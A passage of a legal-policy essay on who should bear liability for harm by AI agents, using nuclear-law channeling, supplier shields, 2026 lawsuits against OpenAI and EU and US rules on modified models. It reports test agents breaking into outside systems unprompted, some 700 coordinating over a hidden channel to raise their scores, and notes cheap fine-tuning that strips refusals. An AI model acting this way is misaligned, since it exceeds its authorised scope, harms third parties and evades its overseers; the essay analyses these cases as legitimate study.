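| Economic channeling, no cap | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Economic channeling, everyone's liability capped at $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| Legal channeling to A, no cap | $900 million | Nothing |
| Economic channeling, with only suppliers' own assets protected | $1 billion | Nothing |

Under legal channeling, the hospital can sue only A, so D is fully protected however small the insurance policy is. The cap also protects D fully, but it leaves the hospital with less money because the hospital can't collect the $400 million that A still has. American nuclear suppliers are safe because their scheme has both a shared policy and a cap. An AI law that copied only the shared policy would leave D exposed to every large accident.

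Under the compromise in the last row of the table, the hospital could sue D and a court could decide whether D had been careless, but the hospital could collect that judgment only from the policy. It could still pursue A, B and C up to the full value of their assets. This leaves the hospital $100 million better off than legal channeling does, because the hospital keeps its claims against B and C. It also creates a court record of D's conduct.

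If each firm owed only its own share, D's potential liability would be much smaller, but legislators would have to decide which firms' shares the policy paid first. If it paid a quarter of each firm's share, D would pay $75 million itself. If it paid suppliers' shares first, D would pay nothing and the hospital would receive $75 million less.

Under every version that protects D, the hospital recovers at most half its loss. A larger insurance policy would solve this, and legislators could ask the suppliers to help pay for it. The charge on American nuclear suppliers for the international compensation fund, which Faure and Vanden Borre describe as a retrospective pool, is a small precedent. If contributions from D, E and similar firms raised the cover to $2 billion, the hospital would recover its full loss and the suppliers would owe nothing more. Insurers would still have to offer that much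 cover, and they have recently been retreating from AI.

### Whether suppliers need the protection

Reactor suppliers got their liability shield because they refused to supply reactors without one. No cloud or chip company appears to have made a similar threat about AI. These companies built their businesses under ordinary tort law, and Google supplied Character Technologies without statutory protection. The nuclear industry's main reason for channeling liability therefore doesn't apply here, at least for now.

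Perhaps suppliers have not asked for a shield because no court has yet ordered one to pay for an AI catastrophe. Goldman warns that broad liability could stop companies from letting others build on their models. But that warning is about developers such as A, which have far more influence over the agent than a chip supplier does. If a supplier such as D did refuse to serve AI firms after a billion-dollar judgment, the argument for a shield would be much stronger.

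A shield would also help least the suppliers that most deserve it. E would probably win its case anyway, so a shield would save it only legal fees and some worry. A shield changes the outcome only for a supplier that would otherwise have lost, which under the present rules usually means one that sold something defective, helped design the dangerous product or knowingly helped a wrongdoer. None of these is a good reason to stop the hospital from recovering damages from a rich defendant.

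Legislators can give suppliers more protection than this. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act shields American gun makers from many lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* reports that in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act barred Mexico's suit against seven manufacturers and a distributor. Like the Illinois bill for AI developers, the Act grants immunity without requiring anyone else to compensate victims, and a similar law for chip suppliers would do the same.

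### What a cloud company can see

The case for keeping suppliers liable is stronger if they can prevent accidents. The chip maker has little power to do so once its chips leave the factory. It can choose its buyers, but it cannot see what they run unless it builds monitoring into the hardware. The cloud provider has more power, because it knows who is paying for each machine and can switch the machine off.

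Proposals for customer checks are modeled on the rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities. Under these proposals, a cloud company would identify anyone renting a large amount of computing power, ask what it was for and report suspicious cases to the government. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It would also require the companies to report when such a customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

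These checks would probably miss C. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, but running one agent may take very few. If A hosts the model, C needs only enough computing from D to run its own program. A check that applies only above a large amount of computing would be more likely to catch a company training a dangerous new model than a company misusing an existing one.

D's ability to respond to abuse matters more in the hospital case. D could cut C off if it noticed C's machines probing thousands of outside networks, or if the owners of those networks complained. If B's version of the model runs on D's machines instead of A's, D may be the only firm besides C that can stop the agent quickly. But like A, D can't easily tell an attack from an authorised security test, and its customers would object if it inspected everything they ran.

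Even so, responding to complaints can cost far less than the harm it prevents. Suppose dealing properly with complaints about C would cost D $50,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of the accident from 3 to 2.9 per cent. That would prevent $2 million of expected damage a year. If D were fully shielded, liability would give it no reason to spend the money.

Present law may not give D a reason to investigate either. If D is liable only for what it actually knows, its safest course is not to look. A team that examines C's traffic and reacts too slowly creates evidence against its own company, much as Google's research helped Garcia argue that Google knew about the danger. Making D liable for what it should have known would remove that incentive, but it would also invite claims over almost anything D's customers did, a result the U.S. Supreme Court wanted to avoid for communications companies.

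### Liability or regulation

The argument for liability is that D knows its own systems better than any regulator does. A regulator might order D to check passports while attackers rented machines through respectable companies. If D had to pay damages for attacks it could have stopped, it would have a reason to look for methods that worked and change them when attackers adapted.

I would trust this argument more if D could see the whole operation.

 

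A customer can split its work across several cloud companies, and each will see only a part that looks harmless. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same problem along the whole chain of firms. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, deployers know the use but may not know the weaknesses, and commercial secrecy keeps them from telling each other. A regulator can require reports from every cloud company and combine them, which no lawsuit against D would achieve.

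Liability could also make D too cautious. D earns perhaps a few thousand dollars a year from a small customer, so if one complaint about that customer might lead to a $1 billion judgment, D will close the account without investigating much. Legitimate security testers would lose their accounts along with the attackers. A regulator can set a standard of proof and give customers a way to appeal.

Reed and colleagues would divide regulatory responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which sells cloud services, funded the research, but the principle does not obviously favour cloud companies. A firm that rents out only hardware would bear little responsibility, while one that also supplies a ready-made model would bear much more.

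Regulation seems the better tool for identity checks, which work only if every provider carries them out. Liability is more useful when D has ignored a specific, credible warning, because a court can judge that without deciding how cloud companies should run their businesses. Liability need not be ruinous to deter D. For example, the shared policy could pay the hospital, and the insurer could then recover up to $100 million from a supplier that had ignored such a warning. If D had to pay the full amount in one year out of a thousand, it would cost D an average of $100,000 a year, twice the cost of dealing with the complaints. The statute would have to allow this expressly, since an insurer normally cannot sue a firm that its own policy covers.

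### Google, Nvidia and shields for a role

The cloud and chip suppliers described so far are separate companies that do nothing else, but Google designs chips, rents out computing and trains frontier models, so it could fill all three roles in a single accident. A law that shielded cloud companies by name or by industry would protect Google from claims over its own models as well as its data centres. A law that excluded developers from the shield would expose Google to claims over other firms' models running in its data centres, while a rival that only rented out computing would be protected.

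Nvidia, best known for chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, whose website lets people publish and download models. Suppose that after the purchase, B downloads A's model there and C runs B's version on Nvidia chips. Nvidia would then have supplied the hardware and run the site that distributed the model. A shield for chip makers should not settle whether a site that hosts models is liable.

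Nuclear law avoids this difficulty by attaching the operator's liability to a particular installation. A company that runs one reactor and sells pumps to another is the operator of the first and only a supplier to the second. An AI statute could do the same by protecting a firm against claims based on supplying chips or computing, whatever else the firm does. The protection would not cover a claim that the firm:

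- trained or modified the model involved in the accident;

- ran that model as a service, with the power to change it or cut off its users;

- substantially participated in designing the agent; or

- supplied a chip or computing service that was itself defective.

Under this rule, D would be shielded as a supplier if it rented bare machines to C. If D instead sold C access to A's model running on D's computers, D could record requests and block users, so it would lose the shield for that service. Google could be liable for a model it trained but shielded when it rented machines to a competitor.

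The rule would also have stopped Garcia from using an ordinary computing contract to show that Google helped design the app, though she could still have argued that Google contributed a model to Character.AI. The parties would then have argued about whether the contract was ordinary, given how far Google had adapted its services to the start-up.

A company could try to avoid liability by putting its model in a small subsidiary and keeping its money in the cloud business. The subsidiary would be the liable developer and the parent a shielded supplier. Garcia made a similar allegation, that the founders had left Google to get around its safety rules and that Google's later $2.7 billion deal left only "a shell of a company" behind. Legislators could deny the shield to a supplier in the same corporate group as the developer unless the developer carried the full required insurance. That rule would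 still shield the supplier of a legally independent start-up that relied on it for money, staff and computing, so the test would have to consider control as well as ownership.

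## Who was the operator in the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, although nobody had told them to. This is the real case closest to the hospital break-in, but the chain of companies behind it was much shorter.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set up the test. According to a later court complaint, about 1,200 agents used a hidden channel to talk to each other during a hacking test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, looking for data that would raise their scores. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk hacking. The models were experimental versions, so no customer was running them and no one outside OpenAI had modified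 them.

In the running example's terms, A and C were the same firm and there was no B. OpenAI would have been liable whether the law put liability on developers or on deployers. It also had the control that justifies a nuclear operator's liability, since it could have changed the models, kept the classifiers on or stopped the test. It had not transferred anything to another party, and it can easily be sued in California.

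At least one supplier was involved. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa*, an Italian news report, names JFrog, whose software OpenAI was using. If that software was defective, JFrog would be in much the same position as the maker of the cracked valve. A nuclear-style law would shield JFrog from liability that it might face under ordinary tort law.

Knowing who the operator is is the difficult condition, though it looks the easiest. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. But according to TecnoAndroid, California alleges that the company has acknowledged losing control of its agents in more than 80 cases and made only 27 of them public. If so, anyone harmed in one of the more than 50 other cases may not know that an OpenAI agent did it. A licence that names the operator helps victims only after they have traced the harm to the licensed activity, and the company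 running an AI agent may be the only one able to do that. A channeling law for AI would therefore need a strict duty to report incidents, or the operator could avoid claims by saying nothing.

### Three suits against one company

By late November, three legal actions over the intrusion were under way. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit organisation in New York, is the first of the three plaintiffs in the table.

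| | LASST | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 (request for an injunction) | 16 November 2026 |
| Defendants | OpenAI | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | OpenAI |
| Legal basis | State anti-hacking and unfair competition laws | Apparently consumer protection | State unfair competition and public nuisance laws |
| Main demands | A ban on unauthorised access to computers | No new models without outside approval of the safeguards, and limits on how OpenAI sells ChatGPT | Safer practices, civil penalties and surrender of profits |

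LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that OpenAI broke the state's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. LASST says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. Its central allegation is that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

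That may be hard to prove, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. LASST points instead to decisions people made, such as disabling the safeguards and giving the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Under a nuclear-style rule, Hugging Face could claim compensation without proving what anyone knew.

LASST also relies on AB 316, a 2025 California law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The law does not determine who the operator is. In the hospital case, A, B and C could no longer blame the agent, but they could still blame each other. OpenAI has no B or C to blame, so AB 316 comes close to settling who is responsible for its agents. It does not settle whether OpenAI broke the anti-hacking law.

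Florida's action is broader. The National Law Review lists the orders Attorney General James Uthmeier wants, and most concern ChatGPT as a consumer product. For example, he wants OpenAI to stop advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable, and to stop offering it to children in Florida. He cites the hacks mainly to support his demand that OpenAI develop no new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Altman is also a defendant. Nuclear channeling would protect an executive from victims' claims for compensation, but not from a state's request for an injunction.

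California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the most recent suit against OpenAI. He claims that the company is a "public nuisance", meaning that its conduct endangers the public at large, and that it misled people about its safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a statement, he called the attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth first (AFP, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*).

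Sources differ on which OpenAI entity is the defendant. Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, names OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite the case as *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, naming the non-profit that controls the company. A short case title usually gives only the first defendant, so Bonta may have sued both. In nuclear law, an authority has already decided which entity is the operator.

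OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit". It said California's suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and it pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI did not dispute in either reply that the agents were its own.

No court appears to have ruled on any of the three actions by late November. California's was six days old when Bonta defended it in his newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. A ruling might not clarify much about channeling, which determines who pays the victim, because the plaintiffs want OpenAI to change its behavior. LASST asks for no damages, Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's suit, and neither state seems to be seeking compensation on Hugging Face's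 behalf.

### When a contractor sets up the test

Other incidents in 2026 arose from tests involving Irregular, a contractor that assesses the hacking abilities of AI models. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google confirmed intrusions by one of its Gemini models.

TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic had similar trouble when its Claude models broke into the live systems of three organisations during security tests. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper cataloguing the year's incidents, lists four at Anthropic in hacking exercises, with the setting given as "partner evaluation". It notes that a review by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, was still under way.

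Meta, Google and Anthropic trained the models in these cases, and an outside firm was involved in the test. Cloud and chip companies presumably supplied the computing. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Google therefore developed the model in its own incident and also supplied Anthropic, a competitor that had incidents too.

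Whether the developer or the evaluator was the operator depends on what "running" a model means. The evaluator may decide what the agents should attempt and which networks they can reach, much as C did when it handed over the passwords. But if the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can still watch the requests and cut them off. A court applying the European expert group's test would then have to decide which of them had more control.

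Under nuclear law, if a maintenance firm working at a licensed reactor sets a safety system wrongly and radiation escapes, the licensed operator is liable to the victims. The firm has to repay the operator only if their contract says so. Under such a rule, Meta's explanation would be no defence against the victims' claims even if it were correct, and would matter only between Meta and Irregular.

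Sending a copy of the model to the evaluator's own computers is more like shipping nuclear fuel to another plant. When fuel is shipped, liability can pass to the receiver, but only if the receiver is also an operator. Under an adapted version of the rule for hauliers, an evaluator could become the operator for the length of a test if it asked to, the developer agreed, a public authority approved and the evaluator had enough insurance. Otherwise, the developer would stay liable. Both firms would know before the test began who would pay for an accident.

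Starting from the developer makes good economic sense, even when the evaluator made the mistake. Suppose firm A hires an evaluator with $50 million in assets, the evaluator sets up the test environment wrongly, and A's agent does the $2 billion of damage to the hospital during the test. Firms B and C are not involved.

- If the tester is the operator and has no insurance, the hospital gets $50 million and A pays nothing.

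- If A is the operator and can pay, the hospital gets $2 billion. If A's contract makes the tester repay whatever it can, A recovers $50 million.

The tester loses everything it has in both cases, so it has the same reason to check its settings. A has a reason to check them only in the second case. Naming A doesn't make the tester less careful, as long as the contract contains the repayment term.

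A tester might refuse to sign such a term, as reactor suppliers did, and if few firms can do the work, A may have to drop the term. The tester would then risk only its reputation. There is also a case for limiting what the tester must repay. Tests of dangerous abilities help developers find problems before release, and a small firm may stop offering them if a single error could bankrupt it. A limit large enough to hurt the firm financially, but not bankrupt it, would keep much of its incentive to be careful.

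### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has described the uncertainty over liability in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, which must warn investors about anything that might seriously harm the business. At the end of September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that the company considered liability for autonomous AI an open legal question. Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that people could sue it over harm its models cause.

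According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the filing raises three legal questions:

- whether the law will treat AI systems like online platforms;

- whether what an agent does counts as a product, a service or something else; and

- whether, and when, an agent's action legally binds the person or organisation that deployed it.

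The second question matters most for the hospital, which may be able to rely on strict liability if the agent's conduct counts as a product but probably not if it counts as a service. The third question is about a different kind of loss, such as an agent signing a bad contract for C.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns Of 'Unknown Legal Risks' From Rogue AI Agents* reports that Anthropic also warned that its contractual limits on liability may not be sufficient or enforceable when customers bring claims over what agents do. Whether such limits are enforceable affects who ultimately pays under a rule that makes the deployer pay first. In the earlier example, a $5 million limit in C's contract left C with almost the whole $2 billion loss. If a court refused to enforce that limit, C could recover much more from A.

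A prospectus is weak evidence of what courts will decide, because companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of: investors may sue over an omission. Still, the prospectus shows that one of the largest developers is unwilling to promise investors that its customers will bear the cost.

According to Free Press Journal, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or the users who instruct them. He then asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result nobody foresaw. His remarks leave both A and C as candidates.

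### What the lawyers expect

Legal experts were predicting negligence claims before any of the three suits was filed. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reported in August that plaintiffs would have to show that the lab that "created, tested or deployed" the agent had failed to guard against foreseeable harm. OpenAI did all three in July. When a contractor is involved, the phrase could describe two firms, and each could argue that the other should have taken precautions.

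According to McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, experts by October considered liability clear in some cases, but courts had not fully tested how existing law applies to AI, particularly where it is hard to prove what a company intended or knew. This problem arises under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, because it requires proof of intent, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out.

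Negligence doesn't require intent, but it does require that the harm was foreseeable. Blycha and colleagues argue convincingly that a company only has to be able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. On their view, a developer can't defend itself just by saying that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. Agents have exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so a company that deploys one ought to know that it might do so too, even if the company can't predict how.

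The argument gets stronger with each incident, since a company could hardly call the eightieth break-in by a test agent a surprise, even if it could plausibly say so of the first. But the argument doesn't identify a single operator. If A and C are separate companies that read the same news, both can foresee the harm, and the hospital has two negligence claims to prove. Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for the deployer a "live legal question". They also warn that if companies had no way to manage or insure that risk, its size would discourage them from using agents at all.

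### A record of 9,001 incidents

These few prominent cases all involve large companies. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compiled a much wider record of incidents to find out whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI causes. They had to work out which organisations were behind each incident, as an injured person's lawyer would also have to.

They combined three public databases of AI incidents and removed duplicates and news reports that described no actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, then read each incident's record and the articles it cited to identify the deployer and the provider, as the EU's AI Act defines them, and any upstream provider. An upstream provider is the firm that supplied the part of the system through which the harm occurred, such as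 a general-purpose model inside another company's product.

In the hospital case, C would be the deployer and the provider of the agent, and whoever supplied the model inside it would be the upstream provider. B's role would be debatable. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI would be both provider and deployer, because the coding rules also count a provider as the deployer when it tests its own system before release. An outside tester counts as the deployer if the system is already on the market. Neither rule clearly covers a contractor testing an unreleased model for its developer, and Irregular is similarly hard to classify as an operator or a contractor.

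The most important result for channeling concerns malicious use, such as fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. Of the 3,828 incidents in this category, 1,706 (about 45 per cent) have no AI actor on record, neither a deployer nor a provider. Many victims therefore cannot identify even one company to sue from the public record.

That does not mean that nobody could have found one. A newspaper may report that criminals used a fake video to steal money without saying which program made it, but a court could order a bank or a website to hand over records that a journalist never sees. On the other hand, reports of some of the remaining 2,122 incidents may name only the company that made the tool and leave the criminal unknown. Released weights that anyone can run make the criminal harder to identify. The 45 per cent figure should not be applied to the hospital's agent, which acted without malicious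 instructions and would be classed as a safety failure, a category that covers only 13 per cent of the incidents.

The study has other limits. The databases depend on news coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and contain too many about large companies in English-speaking countries. Most of the harms are also far smaller than a catastrophe. The coding looks fairly reliable. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels matched a human's with a score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But when a second model checked a tenth of the incidents, the two models agreed less about who had deployed a system (0.66 to 0.84) than about who had made it (0.86 to 0.92), even with written rules and plenty of time. This slightly favours making the developer the operator, since a good rule should give the same answer whoever applies it.

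Channeling is simplest when one firm held several positions, as OpenAI did, but the study does not report how often that happened. Its closest figures are disclosure rates. Companies had already warned investors about the type of risk in 58 per cent of incidents where they only provided the system, 38 per cent where they both provided and deployed it, and 24 per cent where they only deployed it. These rates come from a subset of 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the American securities regulator. The subset leaves out OpenAI, which the researchers link to more incidents than any of those companies except Google's parent, Alphabet. The researchers have published their coding of each incident, so someone could count how often one firm held several positions.

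To address the problem of missing names, Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties every AI agent to at least one identified person or company. It would serve roughly the same purpose for agents as a licence does for reactors, and organisations could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The register would work well for companies like C that want to do business openly, but fraudsters have no reason to sign up, and the 1,706 incidents without a name are all cases of malicious use.

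## When a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility

OpenAI trained, ran and tested the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so no other company had changed the models before the accident. In the hospital case, however, firm B altered firm A's model and supplied the new version to firm C. A law that names one operator has to specify whether A is still liable for that version and, if not, when B became liable.

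### How firm B can change the model

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a request. B can alter the weights or build something around them.

- Fine-tuning might make the model better at managing computer networks, but it can also change what the model refuses to do.

- Further training on a larger scale uses far more data, such as an archive of medical research, and can add knowledge that the original lacked.

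- Merging combines the weights of two models, sometimes by simply averaging them. It takes almost no computing power.

- Added tools and control software, often called scaffolding, leave the weights as they are. B might connect the model to a web browser, a store of passwords and a program that keeps asking it for the next step. A model that could only write text can then act.

Developers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose A used 3×10^26 operations to train a model and B used 10^22 to fine-tune it. Several American bills set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. At that ratio, A spent $300 million on computing and B spent $10,000.

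Those prices are a poor measure of how much each firm shaped the agent's behaviour. Developers use most of the computing to teach a model language, code and facts, then train it to refuse dangerous requests in a much shorter stage. Undoing the refusals doesn't require teaching the model anything new. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with almost any harmful instruction. B, on the other hand, could spend millions teaching the model Icelandic property law without making it any more dangerous.

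Some changes need no training. OpenAI ran its July test without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk hacking, and leaving them out cost nothing.

Often nobody fully understands the modified model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer may not know what the firm plans to do with it. The developer tested the original, and the firm may have tested only whether its version did the new job.

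### Thresholds based on computing power

The EU's AI Act gives most of its duties to the "provider" of a system or model. Under Article 25, another firm becomes the provider of a system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must usually cooperate with the new one and give it the necessary information.

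B's fine-tune would probably not trigger Article 25. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, such as screening job applicants, and B changed what the model would refuse to do without changing its intended use.

General-purpose models have a separate test. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a firm that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. A used 3×10^26 operations to train its model, so the threshold is 10^26. B used 10^22, one ten-thousandth of that, and would have to spend roughly $100 million to reach the threshold. A therefore remains the model's only provider, even if B's $10,000 modification removed every safeguard.

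The threshold is a fraction of the computing used to train the original model, so it also rises with the original's size. A firm that uses 2×10^23 operations to modify a small model trained with 3×10^23 becomes a provider, while a firm that uses 450 times as much, 9×10^25, on A's model does not. If B cannot find out or estimate how much computing A used, the guidelines set the threshold for the most capable models at one third of 10^25 operations, 30 times lower than the real threshold for A's model. Whether B counts as a provider could then depend on whether A had disclosed how much computing it used.

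The two tests determine who must meet the Act's safety and documentation duties and who risks a fine, but not who pays damages. If legislators adopted Bertolini's proposal, which makes the Act's provider or deployer liable, the same tests could also determine whom the hospital sues.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set fixed thresholds. A fine-tuned model would have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer's duties would have extended to the modified copy. B would have fallen short of the compute threshold by a factor of 3,000.

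A compute threshold does let firms know before any accident who is responsible, which nuclear law values. Wang and colleagues accept that such thresholds are easy to verify and apply consistently, but they would use them only where rules about uses and consequences are impractical, the risk is severe and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm.

One worry is that modifiers could change their methods to avoid a compute threshold. European law on genetically modified crops covers plants that breeders alter with recombinant DNA. Some seed producers therefore switched to chemicals or radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with similar traits. The new crops may be no safer, but they fall outside the rule. A modifier could likewise merge two models or write better scaffolding to stay below the threshold. Most modifiers wouldn't need to, since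 their ordinary fine-tunes already use thousands of times too little compute to reach it.

### A test based on danger

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, comes closer to addressing the right question. It treats software as a product and keeps strict liability, so an injured person must prove a defect and a causal link but not fault. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer.

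The directive uses product safety law's threshold for a substantial modification where one exists. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. The cost of the change does not matter. A $10,000 fine-tune that removes a model's refusal to break into networks would increase the risk, so B could become a manufacturer.

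But the condition about foresight could leave A with more of the liability after a thorough risk assessment than after a careless one. If A's assessment predicted that customers would weaken the safeguards by fine-tuning, B's change was foreseen and may not be substantial, in which case A remains the only manufacturer. If A never considered the possibility, B becomes a manufacturer too.

Control also matters, and the directive defines it to include modifications that the manufacturer authorises. If B fine-tuned the model through A's service with A's permission, the change was probably within A's control, so A would be liable for it as the manufacturer.

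Even when B becomes a manufacturer under the directive, A may stay liable for a defect that was in the model when A released it. If both are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. In a nuclear hand-over, by contrast, the new operator replaces the first as the defendant.

B can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product that its change did not affect. A workshop that replaced a car's brakes, for example, can show that the steering failed. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can divide a fine-tuned model this way. They were discussing the American rule that protects makers of sound parts, but that rule also assumes that the part and the finished product remain separate. Fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout the model, so a court could not identify any one component as B's. Judges would have to examine what B changed, how the model's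 behaviour changed and whether that led to the break-in, which would make litigation longer and more expensive.

The directive eases some of the burden on claimants. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and it can order a defendant to disclose evidence. Germany's law also allows such orders against companies that are not defendants, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Someone suing only B might use this to request A's test results. But A could refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and the court would presume from a refusal that the model was defective only if A were a defendant. The claimant therefore has good reason to sue A as well.

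The hospital would need another legal basis to recover its own $2 billion loss, because only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used solely for professional purposes. Patients injured in the break-in could sue A or B. But the directive doesn't require insurance, so the most victims could collect from B would still be its $50 million.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must adopt them. Many will be late. At least three countries have adopted the directive, namely Hungary, Croatia and Germany, which published its law on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's count in early November, which did not list Germany as finished, had twelve countries under way and thirteen reporting no significant progress. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says that a substantial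 modification after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. If A released its model in the summer of 2026 and B modifies it the following January, the old law could govern A's liability and the new law B's.

In the United States, Senator Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act of March 2026 also uses the word "substantially" to determine which deployers are treated as developers. Stone notes that the developer and deployer would be jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm. If A had contributed, the hospital could then recover its full damages from A, whatever B had done.

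B could first argue that it did not "substantially" modify the model, which would succeed if the court judged the change by the effort it took, but not if it judged by the effect. B could also argue that it is not a deployer, because it sells its version to C instead of running it. A judge would consider both questions only after the accident.

### Rhode Island's 2025 bill

Rhode Island legislators instead proposed that the developer pay unless someone further down the chain is to blame. State Representative Lauren Carson introduced the first version of the bill in January 2025 as H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). She and Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored the Senate version, presented it as a law for accidental harm. Legislative Press Bureau's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) quotes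 Gu asking who is responsible when an AI system "does something harmful that the user never intended".

H 5224 took its definitions largely from SB 1047. A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the fine-tuned version was a "covered model derivative".

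The developer was strictly liable for harm to people who were not using the model, on two conditions:

- The AI did something that would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult of sound mind had done it.

- Neither the user nor any firm that fine-tuned, scaffolded or otherwise modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

If a tort requires a state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had it if a person acting the same way would have had it. That would help the hospital, since breaking into a network is usually an intentional wrong. The developer could defend itself by proving that the AI met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or by showing that the AI merely failed to perform as the user expected and did nothing that would be wrongful in a human.

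In the hospital case, A is still the developer because B's fine-tune is far too small to change that. Neither defence applies, because the hospital was not using the agent and a person who broke into its network would be committing a crime. A would owe the full $2 billion unless B or C could have anticipated the break-in.

If courts read "reasonably anticipated" in that exception as broadly as Blycha and colleagues read foreseeability, C could almost always have anticipated something of the kind, and A would almost never be strictly liable. A's liability would also shrink with each new incident, because the danger would be better known.

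The exception could also leave no one liable to the hospital. Suppose C knew that agents sometimes break into other networks and took every sensible precaution, but its agent did so anyway. A would not be strictly liable because C anticipated the conduct, and C would not be liable for negligence because it took those precautions.

Weil (2025), a law professor at Touro University, defended the bill before the committee in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*. He argued that a user who intended or could have anticipated the harm would probably be liable already. The bill would fill the gap left when an innocent user's system harms an innocent third party. Negligence law leaves this gap because courts ask narrow questions. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether driving such a heavy vehicle was worth the danger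 to others. In an AI case, they would ask whether the developer skipped an established safety technique, and Weil thinks the established techniques won't be enough for powerful future systems.

He also doubts that American product liability would help much. It covers commercial sellers and, in his view, would not cover models that developers release free or provide as a service. Its strictest branch deals with manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its design. These are rare in software because every copy is the same.

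Weil is right about the gap, and the bill deals with it well when the only parties are a developer and an innocent user. His account of the exception is too generous, because somebody can anticipate a risk without being careless about it, as C did in the example above.

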